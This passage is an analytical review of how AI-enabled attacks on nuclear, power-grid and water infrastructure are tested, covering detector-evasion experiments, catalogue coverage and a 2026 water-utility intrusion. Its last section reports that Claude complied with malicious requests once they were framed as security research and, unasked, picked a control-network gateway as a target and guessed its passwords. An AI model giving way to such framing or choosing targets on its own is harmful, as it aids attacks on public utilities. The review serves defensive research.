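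The models were for reactor simulators and digital twins, which are computer models that receive data from a piece of equipment and imitate its behaviour. The attacker copies a model by collecting examples of its inputs and outputs and training a new model to give the same outputs. Tools that search for a suitable type of model automate much of this process, so the attacker needs less expertise.

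One automated tool's best copy of a forecasting network correlated strongly with the original overall, but its prediction on a typical curve was clearly different. An attacker who plans to rehearse on a copy needs it to make the same mistakes as the original, and a high overall correlation does not guarantee that.

Reactor data is not public, so the attacker must first obtain the examples. The report suggests bribing an operator, phishing, stealing a security badge or posing as a maintenance contractor. Each of these is a separate attack that a guarded nuclear site has defences against, and the experiment assumed that one of them had already succeeded.

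The student who built the digital twins described how hard it was to construct a test bed. The first fault detector was right every time in both training and testing, which made her doubt the model or the data. When the team moved to a more detailed simulator, the same type of model mistook normal operation for a disturbance 8.67% of the time. The cloud software also kept receiving a steam pressure of 5,000 when the simulator's value was around 6 million. Testing a detector on that feed would have measured the effect of the data-transfer fault rather than the detector's performance.

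The team also flooded the controller and the simulation computer with network traffic. The controller raised an alert, communication stopped and the simulator crashed, which made it difficult to collect any data. Someone writing a scenario might record this as a successful attack on a reactor, but only the simulator crashed, so the test does not show what the attack would do to a real reactor.

The project's lead investigator warned that many of the event sequences in the stories accompanying the prototypes might not be likely to succeed. He still regarded the underlying techniques as a concern for any organisation using machine learning. That seems fair, because the prototypes provide evidence about the techniques but hardly any about the stories.

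### Twelve attacks on a sodium loop

The Napier team started with attacks on the plant and studied how to hide them from a detector. In *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) compared how well different detectors find a range of attacks. They worked at Argonne National Laboratory with data from a real loop of pipes and vessels that circulates liquid sodium, as some advanced reactors do, but contains no nuclear fuel.

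The researchers edited recordings from the loop's sensors to look as they might during an attack, for instance by scaling a temperature, delaying a signal or replaying old data, and did not attack the loop itself. The original recordings gave them an exact record of what each sensor would have shown without the attack, which is rarely available after a real intrusion. They wrote 12 attack scenarios and ran each at five levels of severity, from 1% to 100% of the maximum. With four detectors, there were 240 combinations, although the published averages cover 243 experiments.

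| Detector | What it looks for | Mean AUC | Lowest and highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change point detection | Sudden shifts in a sensor's statistics | 0.785 | 0.219–1.000 |
| Forecasting neural network | Readings that differ from its prediction | 0.636 | 0.568–0.823 |
| Dependency analysis | Broken relationships between sensors | 0.621 | 0.000–0.823 |
| Autoencoder | Readings it can't compress and rebuild accurately | 0.580 | 0.091–0.920 |

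The best detector was a fairly simple statistical method, not a neural network. It came first in 10 of the 12 scenarios, but its average AUC was only 0.785. This means that in about one in five comparisons between a normal moment and a moment under attack, the normal one looked more suspicious.

This detector's default alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of its scores. If normal operation produced scores with the same spread, one normal reading in twenty would cross the threshold. The researchers used one reading every 30 seconds, so the detector would raise 144 false alarms a day. Control room operators would find that many hard to handle, although software could merge alarms that came close together.

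The hardest attack to detect rounded sensor readings, so that 23.47291°C became 23.5°C, and added some random noise. The change point detector relies on tiny natural fluctuations, and rounding removes many of them. Its AUC fell below 0.5 against this attack because the falsified readings fluctuated less than the real ones.

The severity of an attack made little difference to detection in most scenarios, and in two of them the stronger versions were slightly harder to find. Blakely and colleagues suggest that detection has a threshold, so making an attack stronger helps the detector only if the change takes the attack past that threshold. They also admit that they may have scaled the wrong features of the attacks.

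The researchers made detection easier by narrowing the facility's roughly 11,900 data points to 214 that their attacks targeted or that were related to the targets. A plant operator would not know in advance which 214 to watch. However, the attacker benefited from having an insider's access to the data and from detection thresholds that the researchers had not fully tuned.

The plan was to run the attacks and detectors on live data, but the database was too slow, so everything was done afterwards on stored files. The scores therefore show how well the detectors separate two sets of recordings, but not whether an alarm would have come in time for someone to act.

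### From a false number to an unstable grid

The detector studies stop before the attack has any effect on the plant. In *Analysing a multi-stage cyber threat and its impact on the power system*, Al Homoud, Barpanda and colleagues carried an attack through to its physical effect, which written scenarios usually assume. The attack neither uses AI nor targets an AI system, but it is relevant because the last step of an AI-enabled attack on a grid would have to work in much the same way, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

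The team, mostly from Texas A&M University, simulated a standard test grid with three generators and connected it to four virtual computers that exchanged messages in real industrial protocols. One computer represented a utility and another represented a balancing authority, the organisation that keeps supply equal to demand across a region.

In the scenario, an intruder who is already inside the utility's network breaks into a database and changes the recorded output of one generator from 126 to 175 megawatts (MW). The utility passes the false figure to the balancing authority, whose automatic control system uses it to calculate a new target for the generator. It first works out how far the area is from its planned state:

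area error = 10*B*(*f* − 60) + (*T* − *T*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *f* is the grid's frequency in hertz, *B* is a constant that converts frequency into power, *T* is the power flowing between the two areas of the grid and *T*<sub>0</sub> is its value at the start. Since the generator's share of any correction was 1 in this model, the new target is

new target = reported output − 2 × area error.

When the grid is calm, the area error is close to zero and the formula returns the reported output almost unchanged. A false report that the generator was producing 175 MW therefore became an order to produce 175 MW. The utility's own equipment carried out the order, and the intruder never had to send the generator a command.

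The simulated grid's frequency, which should stay very close to 60 hertz, fell almost to zero, rose above 100 hertz and kept swinging until the simulation broke down. But the model had none of the generator controls that normally hold the frequency steady, and on a real grid, protective equipment would disconnect generators and customers long before the frequency got that far.

The researchers recognised the problem and changed the automatic control in their model. They then ordered the same generator to go from 178 to 200 MW, and the frequency rose from 60 to 60.017 hertz. This step was smaller than the 49 MW in the attack, so it was not a repeat of the experiment. But if the effect grew in proportion, 49 MW would have changed the frequency by only about 0.04 hertz. The main difference between this result and the earlier total collapse, both produced by the same laboratory on the same small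 grid, was how the laboratory had modelled the controls.

The team also assumed that nobody would stop the intruder. Their intrusion detection software raised alerts during the break-in, a few minutes before the generator changed its output, but to study the worst case they assumed that the operators had missed them. The alerts are not strong evidence that the software works well, because the researchers had written a rule for the kind of connection they later used in the attack.

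### Model error and physical harm

Xie's *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems* reviews research on AI in power systems, mostly from 2020 to 2025. Many of the studies report accuracy, cost or a similar score without working out what the model's errors would do to voltage, frequency or protective equipment, so they don't show whether a detector's extra mistakes would break a plant. They also tend to use stored data or idealised simulations.

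The Argonne loop has a cold trap, a cooled section where impurities settle out of the sodium. A fan cools the trap, and a controller adjusts the fan to keep the coldest reading at a set temperature. If the true reading is 150°C, a scaling attack might change it to 151.5°C in its mildest form and 300°C in its most severe. The mild version would make the fan run slightly too fast. The severe version would make it blow hard into a trap that is already cool enough. The sodium could then solidify, which happens at about 98°C, and block the pipe.

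An average AUC counts a missed mild attack and a missed severe attack equally, even though the first does almost no harm and the second may cause the plant to lose control of the loop. The rounding attack confused the best detector more than any other attack did. It might do no damage by itself, but an attacker could use it to hide something worse.

Edited recordings also don't capture how a plant responds to a false reading, so real attacks could be easier to detect than the Argonne scores suggest. In a recording, the fan never speeds up, and the readings from neighbouring thermometers stay as originally recorded. In a working plant, the neighbouring readings would begin to fall, giving a detector that compares sensors more evidence. A careful attacker would have to falsify those readings as well. Blakely and colleagues also examined a diagnostic tool that checks for this kind of inconsistency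 by comparing readings with physical laws such as the conservation of energy.

Some researchers do measure something closer to a consequence. In one study that Moradpoor and colleagues summarise, an attack on the data that a power-grid controller receives raised the controller's costs by an average of 8,500%. In control engineering, "cost" usually means a quantity that the controller is set to minimise, so the increase may not be financial, and it does not show that a blackout occurred.

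To connect a detector's mistakes with harm, researchers need to model how the plant, including its protective equipment, responds to the attack. They can then report how often the tank overflows or how many customers lose power, alongside the AUC. The Texas A&M study shows that this is feasible on a small scale, and that the measured harm may depend more on the protective equipment in the model than on the attack.

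### Why tested steps do not make a tested chain

Separate experiments have covered each stage of the attack: using AI to find a utility's protocols (MIT), copying the detector (the Idaho project), getting past it (Napier) and destabilising the grid (Texas A&M). Together they do not amount to a test of the whole attack, because each experiment started with something that the previous one had not supplied.

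| Study | What the attacker started with | What the researchers measured | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Code to edit, or a description of a known attack | Resemblance to existing attack code | Any device to run it on |
| Spirito and colleagues | A reactor model's inputs and answers | Agreement between the copy and the original | Getting the data out of the plant |
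| Moradpoor and colleagues | The detector's training data or the readings it checks | AUC and other accuracy scores | The plant's response |
| Blakely and colleagues | An insider's access to sensor data | AUC | The plant's response and its safety systems |
| Al Homoud and colleagues | A foothold in the network, with alerts ignored | Generator output and grid frequency | The first break-in, and at first the frequency controls |

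The advantage that tests most often give the attacker is access, which another defence would often prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker who has a detector's training data can fool the detector in 80% of attempts, and that restricting access to the plant's records keeps 90% of intruders from getting the data. Then only 8% of intruders would both get the data and fool the detector. The 80% figure would be correct for attackers who already have the data, but a utility that used it as its own risk would overstate that risk tenfold.

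Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can also make an attack look harder than it is, because the steps may not be independent. For example, an engineer's stolen account might open both the records and the controls. Single-step experiments can't detect this because each starts with a new attacker and an uncompromised plant.

Two steps that work separately may also be incompatible. To overfill the tank in the water-plant mapping, the attacker has to report a low level so that the pump keeps running. A method that can change every reading might evade the detector by reporting a high level, but the controller would then stop the pump and the attack would fail. The Napier experiment scored only the detector, so this would still count as a success for the attacker.

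Most of these tests also leave out defenders. In a real intrusion, an early step that triggers alerts can make a later, stealthier step fail. The Texas A&M alerts came minutes before the generator changed its output, which might have been long enough for an operator to block the false report. Whether anyone would have done so depends as much on people and procedures as on software, and researchers can find out only by running the whole attack against a plant whose defenders are allowed to respond.

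## Testing frameworks on collections of recorded attacks

Researchers can also test a framework on attacks that have already happened. The framework's author did not choose what those attackers did, so a good fit is stronger evidence for the framework than a good fit to an invented scenario. With a large enough collection, researchers can estimate coverage, the share of attacks that the framework's categories can describe.

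### Coding an attack

The basic method has four parts:

1. Gather cases by a rule chosen in advance, such as every incident that a public database added in one year.
2. Split each case into steps and assign each step to a category, which researchers call coding.
3. Count the cases that fit, those that do not, and those with too little detail to tell.
4. Have at least two people code the same cases separately, and measure how often they agree.

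*Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) maps an attack on Microsoft's Azure cloud service to ATLAS. The attackers read what Microsoft had published about its models, entered the company's network with valid accounts, and found a model file and its training data. They used these to prepare misleading inputs, reached the live model through an exposed interface, and fed it the inputs. ATLAS has a tactic for each of the six steps: reconnaissance, initial access, collection, attack staging, model access, and impact.

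Steps that don't fit the framework can easily go uncounted when researchers code the attacks. A coder may assign such a step to the nearest category, or drop a case because its report is vague. Either decision may be reasonable, but readers can't judge the coverage figure unless the researcher reports how often each happened.

### Real systems and real attackers

Microsoft employees carried out the Azure attack to test the company's own service. Many other ATLAS case studies are also demonstrations by people who meant no harm. The catalogue's early *Case Studies Page* says that its compilers chose "real world attacks on production ML systems", and it lists attackers ranging from average users to security researchers, machine-learning researchers and a fully equipped red team (people who attack a system with its owner's permission).

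In the first 15 case studies, for example, the fraud against a tax authority's facial recognition system had a real victim. By contrast, researchers at Palo Alto Networks bypassed a detector to show that it was possible, and a group at Berkeley copied commercial translation services.

Some case studies also contain steps that nobody took, which are closer to a worked scenario than to a record. In one, a researcher set up a false company presence on a site for sharing AI models. At one step, the researcher "could have" searched the company's systems for models, and the last step lists harms that might have followed.

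The evidence grades in MITRE ATLAS help a little, but they apply to techniques rather than cases, so a researcher who wants only real incidents still has to read the cases one by one. The grades can also differ within a single technique. In the July 2026 data, gathering public AI materials has the top grade, "realized", but the narrower entry for gathering datasets is only "demonstrated".

ATLAS had 15 case studies in October 2021, according to MITRE. EC-Council, a security training and certification company, gives a more recent figure of 57. Much of the growth comes from companies. The project that Cunningham and Dotter describe added more than 20 case studies, and the security company Trend Micro submitted one based on the poisoning of a cloud-hosted AI model.

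The targets of the first 15 attacks included malware detectors, an email filter, a chatbot and face recognition. None of the attacks concerned a power grid, a water plant or any other industrial site. The 16 organisations that MITRE thanks for contributing to the recent project include five banks but no power or water utility. The closest is probably Siemens, which makes industrial controllers.

MITRE's ATT&CK is a better source of recorded attacks on infrastructure. Its October 2026 release contains 61 campaigns. Ten involve industrial control systems, and the new ones include attacks on American water utilities. Ten is still a small number for testing a framework, and most of those attackers are not known to have used AI.

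### From 89 cases to 93

Tidjon and Khomh examined, among other things, whether ATLAS was complete. They describe their collection as 89 real-world attack scenarios: 15 from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database (which collects news reports of harm involving AI), and 14 from academic papers. But they code only 37 in their main table.

The missing cases all come from the AI Incident Database. The researchers searched it for the word "attack", removed duplicates and looked for tactics or techniques they recognised from ATLAS or ATT&CK. Only 13 of the 60 reports contained any. Several of the 13 described the same event, which left eight cases.

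The other 47 reports might include attacks that ATLAS could not describe, which a test of completeness should look for. Many probably had nothing to do with attacks on AI, and Tidjon and Khomh note that the database often does not clearly describe the attacker's methods. ATLAS's coverage of the usable cases could therefore be anywhere from 22% (13 of 60), if all 47 were attacks it could not describe, to 100%, if all 47 were irrelevant or too vague. Tidjon and Khomh do not say where in this range it falls.

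Some of the eight that did fit are odd. In one, a thief took $50 million from the DAO, a cryptocurrency fund, by exploiting a flaw in ordinary code, with no machine learning involved. In another, poachers got past a South African park's security system and killed four rhinos. Two more concern stickers and other tricks that misled Tesla's Autopilot, and the second seems to be a news report of the laboratory work in the first.

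The coding also required some guesswork. Tek Fog was an app for spreading political propaganda in India, and the researchers thought it might have used a language model to write messages. From this they inferred the ATLAS technique of creating a proxy model, which normally means building a stand-in for the victim's model to practise attacks on. A second coder might well have disagreed, and the study reports no measure of agreement between coders.

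Another problem is that some of the 14 academic papers do not describe attacks. One introduced a way to generate data with paired networks, which PassGAN later used to guess passwords. Another proposes a defence.

The mix of sources affects which tactics the study finds common. Attack staging, the preparation of an attack on a model, is the most common tactic, found in 30 of the 37 coded cases. It appears in all 14 papers and 12 of the 15 ATLAS cases, but in only four of the eight incidents. The first sequence on the study's list of common attack sequences occurs only in papers. A defender who planned around these frequencies would prepare mainly for the kinds of attack that researchers tend to publish.

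Tidjon and Khomh worked on a larger successor, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from the literature. Papers supply 59% of the threats, compared with 38% of the coded cases in the earlier study. This time, a system of AI agents built on GPT-4o extracted the attackers' techniques from more than 300 articles.

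The study by Foundjem and colleagues could reveal threats that did not fit ATLAS, and they list several. These include the theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces, the leaking of training data that a model has memorised, and attacks that use a model's own preferences between answers to improve the next attempt. This makes the study a more informative test than one in which everything fits.

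However, the 2022 study had already matched attacks very like the first two to an ATLAS technique. It coded both the copying of a translation model and the recovery of memorised text as "Extract ML Model". The label suits the first attack, but recovering a model's training text is not the same as extracting the model. Whether the second attack counts as a fit or a gap depends on how loose a match the coder accepts, so two studies can reach different verdicts on the same catalogue without either making a mistake. Researchers can avoid this by writing down, before coding starts, how close a match has to be.

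AI makes coding a large collection of cases practical. Foundjem and colleagues set GPT-4o to allow some randomness in its answers, so the same article could receive different codes on another run. A researcher can easily measure this variation by running the system several times and checking how often the codes match. Matching runs could still share a systematic error, and finding it would take human coders working separately on a sample.

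### A taxonomy that fits everything

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, November 2025) sorts threats into nine domains, which contain 53 narrower threats. The taxonomy is meant to help organisations estimate what AI failures could cost them. Huwyler applied it to 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between 30 May and 17 November 2025, and reported classifying all of them.

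It is hard to imagine an incident that would fit none of the domains, because two of them cover most of what can go wrong with AI. "Misuse" covers any use of AI for unintended, unethical or malicious purposes, and "Unreliable Outputs" covers false or illogical answers that nobody caused deliberately. These two domains accounted for 117 of the 133 incidents (88%). Supply-chain problems accounted for seven more, and the other six domains for the remaining nine.

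A classification this uneven may not serve its purpose well. A faked video of a company director and an employee's unauthorised use of a chatbot both count as misuse, but they differ greatly in how often they happen and how much they cost. The 53 narrower threats could separate them, so counting incidents at that level would have been a better test.

Such a test would also have exposed overlaps between categories. Stealing a model could belong to the "Adversarial" domain, which includes extraction attacks, or to "IP Threat", which includes model theft. A tampered open-source model could count as poisoning or as a supply-chain attack. These overlaps don't reduce coverage, since each case still fits somewhere. But two analysts could count the same attacks differently and so produce different cost estimates.

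To measure this, a second person would have to code the incidents. If two coders assigned incidents at random in Huwyler's proportions, they would agree about 45% of the time. Agreement on 80% of incidents would give a kappa of (0.80 − 0.45) / 0.55, or about 0.64, which is respectable but much less impressive than 80%.

Huwyler acknowledges that bias and gradual loss of accuracy probably look rare because companies do not disclose them. But the paper's methods section dates the incidents from 2019 to 2025 and names unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures, while its results section gives a six-month period and reports misuse as by far the most common. Readers would need the list of incidents and their codes to tell which account is right.

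### Infrastructure studies with few cases or none

In *Strengthening AI Critical Infrastructure Security with the MIT AI Risk Repository*, Carroll recommends two frameworks for protecting AI in infrastructure, ATLAS and a database of AI risks compiled at MIT. To validate them, Carroll reviewed academic papers from 2020 to 2024 on faked media, data poisoning and supply-chain security. The search found 269 relevant articles, 189 of them about faked media.

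Carroll did not code any attacks, so the literature review can show that experts take the problem seriously, but not that a framework describes attacks correctly. The choice of topics also affects what the count means, because seventy per cent of the articles concern faked media, which matters to a bank checking a customer's identity but is a less obvious danger to equipment such as a pump.

In the review's one small practical test, Carroll searched both resources for "poisoning". ATLAS's online tool returned five techniques, only one of which was about poisoning an AI model's training data. The other four were about ordinary attacks on networks and search results that use or mention the word. Carroll concludes that someone without security training could use the tools easily, but that person would first have to recognise that four of the results were irrelevant. Asking a few engineers to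 try the tools would have tested the claim better.

*MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward (2025)* reviews 417 articles that apply the framework in fields such as manufacturing and healthcare. This use is one sign that the framework is useful, but the review does not give a coverage figure either.

By contrast, researchers at Delft University of Technology used very few cases, but of exactly the right kind. In *Advanced Persistent Threat Kill Chain for Cyber-Physical Power Systems*, Presekal, Stefanov and colleagues (2024) argued that neither the Lockheed Martin kill chain nor ATT&CK's industrial catalogue is adequate for analysing long campaigns against power grids. Their own chain runs from the first infiltration to cascading failures and a blackout. They checked it against the attacks that cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and against simulations of a grid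 and its computer network.

The physical stages are an improvement for anyone studying infrastructure, because the original kill chain puts all of them into its last stage. The simulations are also needed, because the 2015 attack is poor evidence of how failures cascade through a grid. The attackers cut the power mainly by opening circuit breakers remotely.

But the two Ukrainian attacks are among the best-known cases in the field, and anyone designing a kill chain for power grids would have them in mind. The chain's fit to these attacks is therefore weak evidence that it would fit others. Presekal and colleagues also mention a 2022 attack on Ukraine's grid. Designers could build a chain from the first two attacks without looking at the third, then check whether it fits the third. The result would be better evidence of how well the chain fits new cases than its fit to the two attacks used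 to design it.

### Finding the costly stages

Recorded attacks can also show which stages of a framework matter most, which a worked scenario can't do because it gives every stage a paragraph, hard or easy. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used records for this purpose in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They reasoned that AI would make the biggest difference where an attack had previously been expensive.

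"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. These records helped in choosing seven common types of attack, such as phishing and malware, but the paper's data on attack costs came from a much smaller exercise.

Ten security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks without AI, including Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. Each expert estimated the days of work and the money needed for every stage of two attacks, assuming that a Google specialist of average skill did the work. A second expert then reviewed or compared the estimates. The researchers valued the work at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

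| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

These shares limit how much AI can save an attacker at any one stage. If AI made installation free, the average attack would cost about 3% less, compared with about 36% less if it made weaponization free. A defender could use the same figures to decide which AI abilities to watch most closely.

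Thirteen attacks are too few for precise averages. Removing SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign that spread through a software supplier's updates, lowers the average cost of the final stage from $525,000 to $16,500. The researchers also chose the attacks for their exceptional impact, so the table describes expensive operations better than simple intrusions like the one at Aliquippa.

The study then tested an AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. The Booz Allen tests show that this result is now out of date. The cost shares should stay accurate for longer because they describe attacks carried out without AI.

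The last stage is again the weak point for infrastructure. Two of the 13 attacks had physical targets, but the techniques that Rodriguez and colleagues list for testing at that stage all involve taking data out of a network. They also did not look for steps that the kill chain could not describe, so the study provides evidence about the relative cost of the chain's stages but not about whether the chain covers every step of an attack.

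### What a perfect score would show

Suppose a researcher draws attacks at random and finds that every one fits the framework. Some attacks that do not fit may still exist, and the size of the sample limits how common they could be. If a share *m* of all attacks does not fit, the chance that *n* random attacks all fit is (1 − *m*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

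*m* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

If the true share of misfits were higher than this, more than 95% of samples of that size would contain at least one misfit.

| Random attacks, all of which fit | Upper bound on the share that would not fit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 37 | 7.8% |
| 93 | 3.2% |
| 133 | 2.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For larger samples, 3 divided by *n* is a quick approximation. As the first row shows, a single case establishes little about coverage, even if it is real and chosen at random. With ten cases, the number of industrial campaigns in ATT&CK, a quarter of attacks could still fall outside the framework. Going from 93 to 133 cases lowers that share by only one percentage point.

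The formula applies only if every case fits. The 93 threats in the study by Foundjem and colleagues did not all fit ATLAS, so the 3.2% bound would apply only to a framework that described them all. The 133 incidents did all fit Huwyler's taxonomy. If they are also a random sample, the 2.2% bound holds, which would be an excellent result.

### Which attacks get recorded

Published attacks are far from a random sample. Before an attack enters a public collection, someone has to notice it, work out what happened, decide to disclose it and write it up. If the collection is about AI, someone must also recognise that AI played a part. Attackers try to avoid detection, and victims often have legal or commercial reasons not to disclose.

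The people who maintain a collection then choose which cases to include. ATLAS's early compilers picked cases to cover a range of attacks, attackers and uses. This suits a catalogue meant to teach people what is possible, but it makes rare attacks look more common than they are. For later additions, CTID (2024) also accepted red-team exercises, so the contents depend partly on what security companies decide to try.

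Google's collection of 12,000 attempts has a similar limit. It includes the use of Gemini, Google's own model, by hacking groups that Google already knew about. A group that Google had not identified, or that ran a downloaded model on its own computers, would not appear in it. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned also represent only the attackers it caught.

For coverage, the most damaging bias is that attacks outside the usual categories may be harder to notice or describe. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of all attacks do not fit a framework, and that these are only a fifth as likely to be published as the rest. Their share of published attacks would be

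(0.10 × 0.2) / (0.10 × 0.2 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%.

This happens to equal the upper bound for 133 cases. A framework could therefore score perfectly on 133 published attacks and still miss one attack in ten, nearly five times the share that the formula allows. Adding more cases from the same source would lower the bound without reducing the bias.

Better reporting would help more than larger samples. In September 2024, MITRE's research centre launched a website for sharing AI incidents, and Carroll notes that contributors can stay anonymous. Anonymity might bring in cases from victims who would never publish them under their own names. Researchers could also ask a few utilities for records of every intrusion they investigated in a year and compare them with the public record.

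A second bias arises when researchers test a framework on the cases used to build it. MITRE writes new ATLAS techniques partly in response to new case studies, so ATLAS will naturally describe its own cases well. Researchers can use the 15 ATLAS cases in the 2022 study and the 26 in its successor to see which tactics are common in the catalogue, but not to judge whether ATLAS is complete.

### Attacks that nobody has recorded yet

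Even a complete record of past attacks would omit those that nobody has tried. Until hackers cut the power in Ukraine in December 2015, no catalogue could have included a confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack, and a utility that prepared only for recorded attacks would have had no reason to plan for one. The best argument for hypothetical scenarios is that an author can write about an attack as soon as it looks possible, before anyone has carried it out or demonstrated it.

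The argument is strongest when technology changes quickly, as AI has. In 2020, waiting for a recorded AI-enabled attack on a power grid would have been a poor way to protect people.

Recorded attacks show only past techniques, but this is less of a limitation than it sounds. New attacks often consist largely of old steps. A catalogue of past techniques could describe most of the Monterrey intrusion, for example. People who write scenarios also have trouble imagining new methods, and Kaloudi and Li took their attack methods from published studies.

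Researchers could measure how much catalogues miss by taking an old release of ATT&CK or ATLAS, coding only the attacks that came to light after it, and counting the steps that fit no category. They would probably find some, since MITRE was still adding techniques involving AI to ATT&CK in October 2026. ATLAS is released monthly, so they could repeat the test often and see how quickly the catalogue goes out of date. If a six-month-old release still covered nearly every step, utilities would have little need for invented attacks to find missing categories. If it missed a tenth of the steps, the researchers would also have a list of those that scenario authors had failed to imagine.

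## A recorded AI-assisted intrusion at a water utility

In January 2026, someone who was stealing data from Mexican government bodies broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey. The intruder's AI model found a possible way into the control network and tried to use it. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) calls this the first documented attempt by AI to reach operational technology (OT). The intrusion is a real case to compare with the kill chain and the smart-grid scenario.

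### Evidence from the attacker's side

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the breaches while testing new ways to observe hackers online. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the publicly available evidence Gambit found included long conversations between the attacker and Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Gambit asked Dragos to examine the part about the water utility. Dragos analysed more than 350 artefacts, mostly AI-written attack scripts.

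This evidence is unusually good on what the AI did, because investigators normally find an attacker's tools but not the requests that produced them. It is weaker on what happened inside the utility. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached or saw any part of the control systems, and a success would probably have appeared in the attacker's own records. However, the attacker could have done something that left no record.

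OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed part of the story. OpenAI said it had banned the accounts and that the attacker had used its GPT-4.1 model to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. Anthropic also investigated and banned accounts.

Accounts of the wider campaign differ. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group that breached nine agencies, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. These disagreements concern the size of the campaign more than what happened at the utility's gateway.

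### What the two models did

Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and carried out much of the technical work. The GPT model sorted the collected data and produced reports in Spanish.

Once inside the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to gather information about it. Within hours, Claude identified the server that passed data between the office and control networks. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* explains that the attacker had not asked it to look for industrial equipment. Claude rated the server a priority target because of its link to critical infrastructure, and noted that a single password protected its login page. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and compiled lists of likely passwords, some factory defaults and others specific to the utility. Two rounds of automated guesses failed, and the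 attacker went back to stealing data.

Claude also wrote the attacker's main program for working inside the network. The program had 49 modules and 17,000 lines of code. When something failed, Claude revised the code and the attacker tried again. The methods were all publicly known. Dragos estimates that AI reduced days or weeks of tool-building to hours. This is an experienced firm's judgement rather than a timed comparison, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for AI to have saved no time.

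A person was still directing the work. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* reports that the attacker entered 1,088 prompts over the whole campaign, which led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt. The attacker also had to persuade Claude, which at first warned that the requests looked malicious but complied after the attacker presented the work as authorised security research.

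### Two passes through the kill chain

The Monterrey attacker got through the kill chain once, in the office network, and stopped partway through a second pass towards the control network.

| Stage | Office network | Control network, through the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reached (implied) | Reached: Claude found the gateway and studied it |
| Weaponization | Reached (implied) | Reached: Claude compiled password lists |
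| Delivery | Reached (implied) | Reached: a script sent guesses to the login page |
| Exploitation | Reached (implied) | Attempted: every guess failed |
| Installation | Reached (implied) | Absent |
| Command and control | Reached: Claude built the channel | Absent |
| Actions on objectives | Reached: the attacker turned to data theft | Absent |

Dragos begins its summary with the attacker already inside, so the first five entries for the office network rest on the reasoning of Hutchins and colleagues that an intruder at the sixth stage must have passed through the earlier ones. That does not always follow, since an intruder with a stolen password, for example, could have skipped weaponization.

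The second pass fits the chain only loosely. A list of passwords is hardly a weapon in the sense Hutchins and colleagues intended, and the intruder sent no malicious file to the gateway. A coder who applied the original definitions strictly would leave two more cells empty.

The order of the kill chain's stages is a bigger problem, because the attacker is supposed to choose a target at the first stage, before the break-in. Here the model proposed the gateway as a target late in an intrusion that had a different purpose. A utility that used the chain to judge its risk might have asked who would want to attack its pumps, and the answer would not have included this attacker.

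ATT&CK has a similar gap. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, August 2026) uses it to classify attacks on a common make of controller. The US agencies put AI-assisted coding under "Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence", a technique which records that an attacker has acquired AI. ATT&CK also has categories for exploring a network. In the ATT&CK release the agencies used, neither the AI technique nor the network categories would show that a model, rather than a person, had picked the target.

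The gateway needs the same defences whoever picked it, so this matters mainly when the framework is used to decide which attackers to worry about. A utility making that decision should now include data thieves who know nothing about water. Dragos makes the same argument, pointing out that attackers who specialise in office networks far outnumber those who specialise in OT.

### Comparison with the 2020 scenario

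Kaloudi and Li were right in their smart-grid scenario that AI would help with reconnaissance and preparing an attack. But their scenario had a separate program for each job, while the Monterrey attacker had a general-purpose model that could read a manual, write code and suggest what to do next.

The scenario relied on neural networks better suited to stolen password files than to login pages. In the intrusion, Claude faced a login page and combined factory defaults with guesses based on the victim, which any patient person could have done. Using AI saved labour, but the guesses still weren't good enough.

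Unlike in the scenario, no malware spread by itself from device to device, and no failure cascaded through the city. The water system kept running, as far as anyone has reported.

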